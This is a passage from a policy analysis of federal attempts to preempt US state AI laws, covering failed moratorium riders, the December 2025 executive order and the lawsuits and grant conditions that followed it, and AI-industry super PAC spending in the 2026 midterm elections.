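Supporters of preemption soon tried again. In September Michael Baumgartner, a House Republican, introduced a separate bill with another temporary moratorium, the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). In November House leaders turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill. Congress passes it every year, so members often attach unrelated measures to it. Kraus (2026) notes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022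 has gone through this bill.

Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, revealed the plan on 17 November. Trump endorsed it the next day, calling for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". Sacks and Scalise led the effort, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reports that they wanted to head off new rules in New York and California. Newsom had already signed SB 53, and Hochul had yet to decide on the RAISE Act. Frontier safeguards therefore mattered more in this second attempt than they had in the spring.

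The attempt to put the measure in the defence bill failed within about two weeks. On 2 December Scalise told reporters that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, but that Republicans were still looking at others. The provision never reached a floor vote, so it is unknown how many members would have supported it.

Unlike the budget bill, the defence bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans needed at least seven Democrats even if none of their own members defected. Scalise's side had little to offer the Democrats. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) describes a proposal to override most state AI laws without a new federal framework. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the plan "a poison pill", an addition that could sink the whole bill. Several Republican lawmakers and governors also opposed it, according to Neenan (2025).

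The opposition was also better prepared. Much of the summer coalition was still in place, and it had less to explain because the 99 to 1 vote had made the issue familiar. On 26 November House members sent congressional leaders a letter, published by Matsui (2025), opposing the defence-bill plan and related proposals. MacKenzie, in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, credits parents, faith leaders, unions, whistleblowers and state lawmakers with stopping the plan. MacKenzie writes for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which was part of the campaign and had reason to praise it. The need for Democratic votes may have been enough by itself to defeat the plan.

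### What another attempt could achieve

Adding a clause to a large bill takes little extra effort when lobbyists are already working in Congress. If the clause fails, state laws stay as they were and its supporters can try another bill. Opponents have to notice and defeat every attempt, because a single industry success would suspend many laws at once. Federal veto points still protect enacted state laws, but reconciliation removes the 60-vote hurdle, and must-pass bills make the other hurdles easier to clear.

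Repeated attempts at preemption can also backfire. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argues that the second defeat may have hurt the industry more than the first, with lasting consequences. By asking for so much while offering no federal rules, the companies gave very different groups a reason to work together and practice at it. The second campaign against preemption was faster than the first, when weeks passed before many members knew what was in the bill.

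A narrower proposal would be harder for this coalition to defeat. Congress could explicitly exempt laws on children, artists, consumer fraud and employment, and override only state rules on how companies develop frontier models. Musicians would keep the ELVIS Act, and most governors would keep the laws they had mentioned with pride. Frontier safeguards would then depend on the much smaller number of people who care about them for their own sake. Adding modest federal safety rules might also attract enough Democrats to reach 60 votes. Whether that would weaken protection overall would depend on how the federal rules compared with the state ones.

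Even a short moratorium could matter a lot if the closing-window argument is right. The Cruz–Blackburn version would have lasted until 2030. States could then have resumed regulating, but AI companies would have had five more years to grow richer and more important to the economy. The Center for American Progress made a related point about the ten-year version, noting that large language models did not exist a decade earlier and that industry leaders expected AI with human-level general abilities within the next decade.

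The threat of a moratorium might also discourage states from legislating at all, since few legislators want to spend a session on a law that Congress may soon suspend. It didn't stop New York and California, the two states that mattered most for frontier AI. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act while the Senate was considering the ban, and California enacted SB 53 between the two federal attempts. Smaller states, with less money to defend their laws in court, may have been more cautious. Trump increased the pressure on them in December 2025 with an executive order against state AI laws, and preemption bills returned to Congress in 2026.

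## What have the executive orders against state AI laws achieved?

On 11 December 2025, nine days after House leaders gave up on putting preemption in the defence bill, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed federal agencies to challenge the laws in court, withhold grants from states with such laws, and work towards federal rules to replace them. Almost a year later, no court had struck down a state AI law at the administration's request, and agencies had missed several of the order's deadlines. California's and New York's frontier laws remained law. The order probably had its greatest effect on legislators, particularly those in Republican states who wanted to avoid a quarrel with the White House.

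### What the order told agencies to do

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and a federal agency can override one by regulation only where Congress has given it that power. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, points out that Trump's order does not preempt any state law or claim to. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has made the same objection at each step. Four days after Trump signed the order, EPIC's president, Alan Butler, wrote that Trump "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

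The table follows the order's text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| Instrument | Legal power behind it | Due | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | The department's right to bring and join court cases | 10 January | Set up on 9 January; the department backed a company's lawsuits in Colorado and Minnesota |
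| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state AI laws | None over states; the list guides other agencies | 11 March | Still unpublished in spring |
| Conditions on leftover broadband money | Commerce's control of the grant programme | 11 March | Delayed; states still waiting for guidance in late September |
| Conditions on other grants | Whatever discretion Congress gave each agency | No deadline | Left to each agency's review |
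| Proceeding on a federal AI disclosure standard at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Disputed | 90 days after the Commerce list | Clock had not started in spring |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement on state laws that make AI "deceptive" | The federal ban on deceptive business practices | 11 March | Draft issued for comment on 1 July |
| Recommended legislation | None unless Congress passes it | No deadline | Published on 20 March |

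S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026) reported on the memo that created the task force. In November, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reported that the Justice Department had also set up a group with a different job, coordinating enforcement against AI misuse.

Much of the plan depends on the Commerce list. States on it would lose broadband money, the task force could choose its targets from it, and the FCC's 90 days begin only when Commerce publishes it. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) noted in spring that the list had not appeared, which left companies unsure which laws the government would challenge next. In late November, a Broadband Breakfast article on the year's main attempts to override state AI laws named the order, the recommended legislation and the draft FTC statement, but mentioned no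 published list or later executive order.

A draft order that leaked in November 2025 explicitly targeted frontier safeguards, criticising SB 53 by name and dismissing catastrophic risk as "purely speculative". The final order names only Colorado's law, which Bullock thought reduced the likelihood of action against SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable". However, the order directs Commerce to identify laws that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act require is disclosure.

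The exemptions limit only what Trump's advisers recommend to Congress. He told them not to recommend preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure or a state's own use of AI. The task force can still sue over a child-safety law, and agencies can still try to withhold grants because of one.

### The legal arguments

Without a new statute, the administration has to show that a state law conflicts with an existing federal law or with the Constitution. Congress has passed few laws on AI, so state laws have little to conflict with. The order therefore relies on old statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes.

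The FTC argues that a state law against discriminatory outputs may force a model to give false answers, while federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers. On 1 July the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a draft statement that such a law is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with the federal ban. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Bullock had already found the theory weak, because Colorado's law covered only discrimination that was otherwise unlawful, and an altered answer need not deceive anyone if the company explains the change. A policy statement cannot preempt a law by itself, though companies could cite it in court. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the law at the centre of the proposal.

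An FCC standard could do more damage to frontier safeguards, because the order asks the commission to consider disclosure rules that would override conflicting state rules. But the FCC's powers come from the Communications Act, which covers telecommunications services, and an AI model isn't one. The Supreme Court has also made it harder for agencies to find major new powers in old statutes. Bullock quotes Lawrence Spiwak, who firmly supports preemption but thought the FCC was "highly unlikely" to succeed.

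The argument about interstate commerce seems to have come from the industry. In September 2025 Andreessen Horowitz argued that some state AI laws unduly burden trade between states, and Bullock presumes the order refers to this argument. The firm relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 case in which the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona rule requiring cantaloupes grown in the state to be packed there. Under *Pike*, a law that treats local and outside businesses alike can still be invalid if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits.

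Andreessen Horowitz said laws like the RAISE Act were unlikely to make anyone much safer, so even moderate costs would be excessive. Bullock's stronger reply relies on National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023). In that case, the Supreme Court said that states generally violate the dormant Commerce Clause only when they deliberately favour their own businesses, and that elected representatives should usually weigh costs against benefits. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to large developers wherever they are based, whereas a law that exempted a state's own AI companies would be much more vulnerable to challenge.

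The free speech argument is harder to assess. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, argues that a state violates the First Amendment when it controls what a model may produce or how a developer shapes its answers. If a court accepted this argument broadly, many state laws could be at risk, including those on deepfakes. Frontier disclosure laws might survive, since governments have long required companies to publish facts about their products. But a safety framework also contains a developer's judgements about future risks, and a company could argue that the state can't compel it to publish opinions.

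### The lawsuits

The Justice Department's first court action against a state AI law was in Colorado. On 9 April 2026 xAI sued to block the state's 2024 AI Act, which was due to take effect on 30 June. xAI made six constitutional claims, mostly about free speech and equal protection (JURIST, *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*). The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on 24 April. It argued that the law violated equal protection, both by making companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups and by exempting discrimination meant to promote diversity. The order had specifically suggested challenging state laws for regulating interstate commerce or conflicting with federal regulations, but the department used neither argument.

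On the day the department intervened, it joined xAI and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in asking the court to pause the case. Weiser said in the motion that he would not enforce the law or any replacement until he had finished writing the rules for it (quoted in StateScoop, 2026). A magistrate judge granted a pause on 27 April. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that companies would not be penalized for violations up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request to block the law. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gave xAI until 28 days after the final rules to make that request, and the order also covers any replacement law.

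Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed a replacement law on 14 May. According to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026), the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement was still suspended in October, when Weiser was due to hold a hearing on the rules. xAI therefore obtained a long delay without a court ruling that Colorado's law was unconstitutional.

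xAI had less success in Minnesota, which banned AI "nudification", the use of AI to add realistic intimate parts to pictures of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it was an overly broad restriction on speech. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused an emergency order on 31 July because xAI had waited nearly three months after the ban became law to sue. The state then asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that xAI had no right to sue and that the ban was constitutional.

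In August, the Justice Department backed xAI with a statement of interest, a filing that gives the government's view without making it a party to the case (Constantin (2026), *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September the judge refused to suspend Minnesota's nudification ban while the case continued. He found "without hesitation" that the balance of harms favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. He did not rule on whether xAI's free-speech argument was likely to succeed. The company appealed the same day.

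Neither case concerned a frontier safety law, and xAI started both. Companies could already sue before the order, so these cases might well have gone ahead without it. The department's support makes xAI's arguments look more serious and may encourage other companies to sue. But supporting xAI against a nudification ban was politically awkward for an administration that had exempted child-safety laws from its proposal to Congress.

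### The broadband money

Bullock thought the order's grant conditions had the most potential to affect state legislation. Unlike the final version of the moratorium, which affected only states that accepted new money, the order covers broadband funds that states already expected. The administration had about $21 billion left in the broadband programme after cutting the cost of building networks. The order would deny a share of that money to any state on the Commerce list "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

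It is uncertain whether the law allows broadband funding to depend on a state's AI laws. In November 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island blocked a similar attempt by the Transportation Department to require grant recipients to help enforce immigration law. The judge found that the department had exceeded its authority, acted arbitrarily and violated constitutional limits on spending conditions. States could make some of the same arguments. Congress set a formula for distributing the broadband money and did not mention AI laws, and a duty to publish a safety framework seems unlikely to stop anyone from laying cable.

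But the broadband statute favours the government more than the transport statutes did. It exempts these grant decisions from the usual rule against arbitrary agency action. In lawsuits under the statute, courts can overturn decisions only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States would have to persuade a court that these limits don't apply when an agency exceeds its powers. Bullock thought they had at least a decent chance, but warned that even if they eventually won, years of delay could discourage some states from legislating.

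The administration never tested the condition. On 6 March, five days before the deadline, NTIA said it needed more time to decide how states could spend the money and which states might be ineligible (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026). In June its head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee to expect guidance "this summer" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). In September NTIA directed some of the money to homes and businesses that still lacked service, but further guidance was not imminent (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). States were still waiting at the end of that month (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

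This delay has punished states poorly for their AI laws, because states without such laws have been waiting too. A state also can't regain its money by repealing a law if the agency has not said which laws are the problem. The uncertainty may still deter legislators who don't want to risk losing funds over an AI law. Community Networks' *BEAD 'Non-Deployment' Fund Guidance A No Show, Creating More Delays* reports that 164 state legislators asked Commerce in December 2025 to release the full amount, so the funds clearly matter to them.

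In November, California accepted $1.4 billion in federal broadband funding but told Commerce that the conditions were vague and did not override state laws. Neenan (2026), in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*, reports that advocacy groups had urged the state to refuse the money because they feared it would lose its regulations. California's many AI laws had evidently not disqualified it from the programme, though the administration gave its objections little weight.

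The order also directs agencies to consider conditions on their other discretionary grants, which make up more than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion that the federal government gives state and local governments each year. An agency could require a state to promise not to enforce its AI law while it receives the money. This could eventually threaten state laws much more than the broadband condition does, but the threat would vary by grant, and most of these programmes have nothing to do with AI.

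### Did federal pressure discourage states?

Colorado looks at first like the order's main success. Less than three weeks after the Justice Department went to court, the state repealed the one law Trump had attacked by name. EPIC complained that the replacement, which relies mainly on notices to consumers, removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) attributes the effort to replace the law partly to outside pressure.

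But Polis and the technology industry had called for changes to Colorado's law since the day he signed it in 2024, and the legislature had already postponed it once before the order. In March 2026, before xAI sued, Polis proposed dropping the requirements for bias audits and detailed plans to reduce risks. According to Bullock, he disliked the law so much that he supported broad federal preemption to get rid of it. The lawsuit probably made the rewrite easier to finish and harder for the law's defenders to resist, but Colorado would probably have weakened the law anyway.

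Utah is a better test of federal pressure because Republicans run the state and the bill concerned frontier AI. Sponsored by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, it would have made frontier developers publish safety and child-protection plans. Axios reported in February 2026 that the White House had written to a Utah Senate leader to oppose the bill. It did not pass, and the letter probably contributed, though many bills fail in Utah's short session without federal opposition.

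A law in Utah would have added little to what California's law already required the largest developers to disclose, so its main value would have been political. Republican governors and legislators helped defeat the moratorium in 2025, and a frontier AI law in a Republican state would have given that state's senators a reason to defend such laws. If federal pressure keeps these laws confined to Democratic states, a future preemption bill will be easier to pass.

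States with Democratic governors kept passing AI laws. In New York, Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed his order, and Illinois later adopted its own frontier transparency law. Minnesota passed its nudification ban, and California enacted another AI law, SB 813. Connecticut began requiring employers to say in mass-layoff notices whether AI was involved. The order did not stop state lawmaking, but these examples don't show how many bills legislators weakened or decided not to introduce because of it.

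State officials can also act without any AI law. On 14 October 2026, attorneys general from eight states sued OpenAI under ordinary laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. They alleged that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). The order targets state AI laws, and general consumer laws are much harder to preempt because they apply to every business. In September, despite the threat of lawsuits and lost grants, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general had urged Congress to regulate AI development immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026).

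### A substitute for an act of Congress

The order was mostly a substitute for a law that Congress had refused to pass. It pursued the same goal as the failed moratorium and used the same broadband programme for leverage. The president could order lawyers to sue, order officials to draft rules, and delay funding, but he could not make a valid state law unenforceable. A later president can also withdraw the order alone, whereas repealing a preemption statute would require Congress to act.

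The order still took some leverage away from the states. A legislator in a small state now has to consider a possible federal lawsuit and years of uncertainty over grants before sponsoring an AI bill, and the administration can easily create that uncertainty. Utah probably lost real leverage and Colorado a modest amount. Any loss was hard to see in California and New York, which have the frontier laws that matter most here.

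The survival of those laws is encouraging but weak evidence that safeguards can last, because the federal government had not yet seriously challenged them in court. Both cases that the Justice Department supported began with a company willing to sue. Anthropic supported SB 53, and the largest developers already published much of what it requires, so few of them have a strong reason to challenge it. A stricter law, such as New York's original ban on releasing dangerous models, would be much more likely to prompt a developer to sue with federal support.

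## What did AI super PACs get for their money in the 2026 elections?

Election spending can affect who writes future laws, whereas lawsuits and executive orders can only attack existing ones. By 4 November 2026, the day after the midterms, AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, as Sataua reported in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026). Groups that wanted light regulation won almost all their primaries but lost most of the competitive general elections they entered. Their main target, the New York legislator Alex Bores, lost, but to a rival who also campaigned on AI safety. The spending may have made some legislators more cautious, though there is little public evidence of this. The attacks also helped supporters of safeguards raise money.

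### Who paid for the campaigns

The super PAC network Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, also lists Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the AI company Perplexity as donors. The network supports light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Its lead committee passes money to Think Big, which spends on Democrats, and American Mission, which spends on Republicans. The network also has an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI.

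Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, launched a few months later to counter it. Brad Carson, a former representative from Oklahoma, leads its Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC. Chris Stewart, a former representative from Utah, leads its Republican arm, Defending Our Values. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action. Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. That restriction probably matters less than it sounds, because a gift that covers a group's other costs frees other donations for campaigning.

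The networks say they have raised much more than their super PACs have reported. Leading the Future said in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)). In early July, Citation Needed's *Networks* put the total for Leading the Future's three super PACs at $75.8 million. The rest was presumably in the nonprofit or in pledges. Public First Action said on 30 June that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)), but by early July its three super PACs had reported raising only $9.2 million, even though they had already spent $20.8 million. Super PACs must report large campaign expenditures within a day or two but name their donors only monthly or quarterly, so voters could see Public First's advertising well before they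 could find out who had paid for it.

Neither network is very open about its donors. Both have nonprofits that don't have to name their donors, and the tracker lists $30 million that Public First Action received from undisclosed sources. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Intercept, Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

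Meta stayed out of both networks and set up its own committees, mainly for state elections. Forge the Future works in Texas and Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois. The tracker also lists two Meta committees that had not begun spending, American Tech Excellence with $45 million and META California with $20 million. Meta and Google jointly back another super PAC for California's legislative races, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). By August 2026, more than $20 million in AI money, mostly from Meta and Google, had gone into state-level races, according to an advocacy group's count reported by the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). The $79 million total for Congress excludes all of this, even though states had passed the only frontier safeguards in force.

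### Which side spent more

By 6 November, groups that wanted more regulation had outspent groups that wanted less by $44.4 million to $27.9 million, according to a tracker run by the news site Transformer and cited by Gage. The tracker's total of $72.3 million is lower than Sataua's because the two counts cover slightly different groups. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, found a similar amount on the industry side a week earlier, just over $29 million, of which $18.5 million went to Republicans and $11 million to Democrats.

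The closing-window argument predicts a widening gap in the industry's favour. That gap did not appear in this election, at least in money spent. But Leading the Future had more money that it chose not to spend, and Public First depends heavily on Anthropic and its staff, who could later withdraw their support or change their aims.

Other groups that favoured regulation were less dependent on a single company. Guardrails Alliance, backed by technology workers and teachers' unions, had raised $11.7 million by mid-October, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, funded a super PAC called You Can Push Back.

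The AI super PACs also accounted for only about 2% of outside spending on the House and Senate races, which totaled $3.69 billion according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026).

### The model they copied

Leading the Future based its strategy on Fairshake, a super PAC network that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. The two networks share a strategist, according to Citation Needed. Fairshake collected far more money than it needed for any one race, then supported friendly candidates in both parties and attacked a few who favoured stricter rules. It put $200 million into the 2024 elections, according to a CNBC article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu, although Sledge mentions only tens of millions. Congress passed a major crypto law in 2025.

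Fairshake's intended audience was other politicians, so it did not need to change voters' minds about crypto, and its advertising rarely tried to. If a senator who has criticised the industry loses after heavy hostile advertising, colleagues may decide that opposing a crypto bill is not worth the same risk. Even unspent money can have this effect. In 2024 Fairshake helped to defeat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, and took credit almost at once. Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career", as White recalls in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

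AI super PACs followed this approach closely. Researchers who had collected more than 175 of their advertisements by August found that most did not discuss AI as a campaign issue. In the Illinois primaries in March, AI and crypto groups mostly promised that their candidates would fight President Trump and support liberal policies (Fortune, 2026). Such advertisements can help a candidate win, but they make the result hard to interpret, because a vote cast after seeing an advertisement about Trump does not show what the voter thinks about AI regulation.

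By early July, Leading the Future had spent about twice as much supporting candidates ($16.5 million) as opposing them ($8 million). Nearly all of the $8 million went against Bores, and none went against Republicans.

### Early wins in the primaries

By 9 July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, according to the CNBC article. Two had not yet faced voters, and one, Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois, had lost. The early winners included Chris Gober in Texas (Texas Tribune, 2026) and Laurie Buckhout, a North Carolina Republican whose primary campaign the network supported with $509,000.

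Crypto money also supported some of that year's primary winners. White, for example, counts Jasmine Clark's win in a Georgia Democratic primary among the crypto industry's successes. Anyone who treats the two industries as one could easily credit AI companies with such wins by mistake.

Public First had done almost as well by July. It had backed candidates in 11 races, and all of them except Bores had won. Both networks could win nearly everywhere because they rarely entered the same race. Their success is better evidence of how they chose candidates than of what voters thought of AI. Axios similarly reported in July that candidates were not yet definitively winning or losing on AI alone (*Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026).

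### The Bores race

The exception was the Democratic primary on 23 June in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Outside groups spent more than $40 million in total on the race, the most expensive House primary of the election cycle. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

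Estimates of the AI money vary. Sledge attributes $21.3 million to the two networks, which would be 42% of everything they spent on primaries. The Arizona Capitol Times, which counted three committees, put spending in Bores's favour at nearly $19 million. But by each count, more AI money appears to have supported Bores than opposed him.

Leading the Future wanted Bores to lose, and he did. It kept the best-known author of a state frontier law out of Congress, and other ambitious legislators have probably noticed. But the winner also wanted AI safeguards, so the industry gained little in policy. Public First spent nearly twice as much and also failed to secure a victory. Adam Kovacevich of the trade group Chamber of Progress told Fortune (2026) that Bores's backers had hoped to claim credit for sending an outspoken supporter of AI regulation to Congress.

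It is unclear how much the attacks contributed to his defeat. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes a critic who inferred, because Leading the Future did not celebrate, that the network knew it was not responsible. That inference is too strong, since the network may have wanted less attention after a race that had made its donors famous. The two sides' advertising could also have largely cancelled out, leaving voters to choose between the candidates for other reasons.

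### What happened in November

After the primaries, both networks mostly avoided close races between the parties. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general elections by 26 October and had $34 million in cash. It eventually spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

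Figures that combine AI and crypto give the opposite impression. White's *Election results*, part of the Tech Influence Watch project, which tracks both industries, put their combined general-election spending at $112 million as of election night, including $92.4 million in competitive races. Most of that was crypto money. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone to stop Sherrod Brown from returning, but he won.

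Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive general election was in South Carolina, where American Mission and a linked super PAC, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7%. White counts about $4.1 million, including money spent in Graham's primary runoff, and Gage found $3.2 million in federal records. All three totals are far more than Leading the Future spent on its other competitive general elections.

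The table uses amounts from Sataua and White, and covers spending over the whole election cycle.

| Race | Candidate and network | AI spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Darline Graham (Republican), Leading the Future | $4.8m | Lost |
| Montana 1st District | Aaron Flint (Republican), Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Laurie Buckhout (Republican), Leading the Future | $509,000, in the primary | Lost |
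| Florida 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat), Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won |
| Florida 25th District | Scott Singer (Republican), Public First | $857,000 | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Rhett Marques (Republican), Public First | $960,000, in the primary | Lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Manny Rutinel (Democrat), Public First | $600,000 against his opponent | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | Pete Ricketts (Republican), Public First | About $274,000 | Won |

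Party explains these results better than AI policy does. In Florida, the Democrat supported by Leading the Future beat the Republican supported by Public First. Gage names four other Democrats who won and four Republicans who lost from Public First's list, some of whom appear in the table. Across both networks, all five Democrats named by Gage or listed in the table won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, so a Republican in a close race was likely to lose whoever paid for the advertising.

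One of the winning Democrats was Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and now has a seat in the House. His victory matters for the closing-window argument because no state legislator had a longer record of promoting frontier safeguards. But San Francisco is a safe Democratic seat, so his win is weak evidence of how voters in a swing district would respond to such a record.

Tomorrow Together, a group led partly by a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, opposed six of the industry's allies, and all six lost. So did all five that Guardrails Alliance opposed in the general election. But both groups opposed Jon Husted in Ohio, and nine of the ten candidates were Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. A week after the vote, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that it was unclear how strongly AI had affected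 the congressional results.

### Why win rates mislead

After the election, a Fairshake spokesman said the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, divided the network's 2026 races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Her figures total 84 wins in 92 races, slightly different from the spokesman's.

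Fairshake's record of 84 wins in 92 races is clearly compatible with its money having had no effect. It would still have won the 74 races with favourites and, if the 18 competitive races were evenly matched, about nine of those, for a total of 83 wins, or 90%. This comparison is rough, because the competitive races were probably not all even contests. Fairshake did worse in dollars, since about half of the $154.5 million it spent backed losers.

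Leading the Future's record changes in the same way. Its candidates had won 25 of the 26 primaries decided by 9 July (96%), but they won only one of the four general elections shown in the table. About 96% of the roughly $6.2 million it spent on those four candidates over the cycle went to losers. Its one win, in Moskowitz's district, may not have been competitive. Tech Influence Watch uses late-October ratings from the Cook Political Report, an election forecaster, and White's list of 16 competitive races based on those ratings does not include the district. By that standard, Leading the Future lost all three of its competitive races.

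In her results for 4 November, White listed 12 competitive races that had been decided by then. The side backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine of them. Three of the 12, in Ohio, Wisconsin and Texas, involved only crypto money. AI groups spent money in the other nine, where they lost six, won two and had a mixed result in North Carolina after spending on both sides. Public First backed the winning side in both victories, and groups that wanted light regulation won none of the nine.

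Four of the six defeats involved Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that spent $810,000 supporting Susan Collins in Maine, about $1 million supporting Mike Rogers in Michigan and $171,000 supporting Ashley Hinson in Iowa. It also bought an advertisement in Kansas, where Roger Marshall lost. All four candidates were Republicans running for the Senate in a year when their party did badly, so their defeats don't prove that AI money hurt them. Fairshake's 74 wins were easy ones, and they don't prove that crypto money helped either.

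The number of wins also depends on how a win is defined. Citation Needed's *Elections* page typically counts a race as a success for the industry when a candidate it supports wins or one it opposes loses. Under that rule, Bores's defeat was a success for Leading the Future, even though the winner agreed with him about AI safety.

### What research finds about campaign money

Political scientists have found that campaign spending changes fewer votes than its critics usually assume. Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), and their best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact on voters' choices in general elections was zero. Most people already know which party they prefer, and an advertisement seldom changes that. The study found that campaigns can persuade more voters in primaries, where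 voters cannot rely on party labels. The AI networks spent most of their money in primaries, which fits this finding.

Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw found larger effects in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), particularly in races below the presidency, where voters know less about the candidates. An unknown candidate for Congress or a state legislature may therefore gain from a large advertising campaign, but a strong national swing between the parties can still outweigh that gain.

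Evidence that donations change how legislators vote is also weaker than many people expect. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder reviewed dozens of studies, most of which found no significant effect on votes. Donors often give to legislators who already agree with them, so legislators may vote as their donors want even if the donations didn't influence them.

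Money does seem to buy access. In another experiment, Kalla and Broockman (2016) had an advocacy group request meetings with congressional offices. The offices were three to four times as likely to provide a member of Congress or a chief of staff when told that the attendees were donors. AI executives and other industry-linked donors gave directly to leaders of both parties in this cycle, including about $109,000 to the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and $104,000 to the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. These sums are tiny next to the super PACs' budgets, but they may do more to get a lobbyist a meeting.

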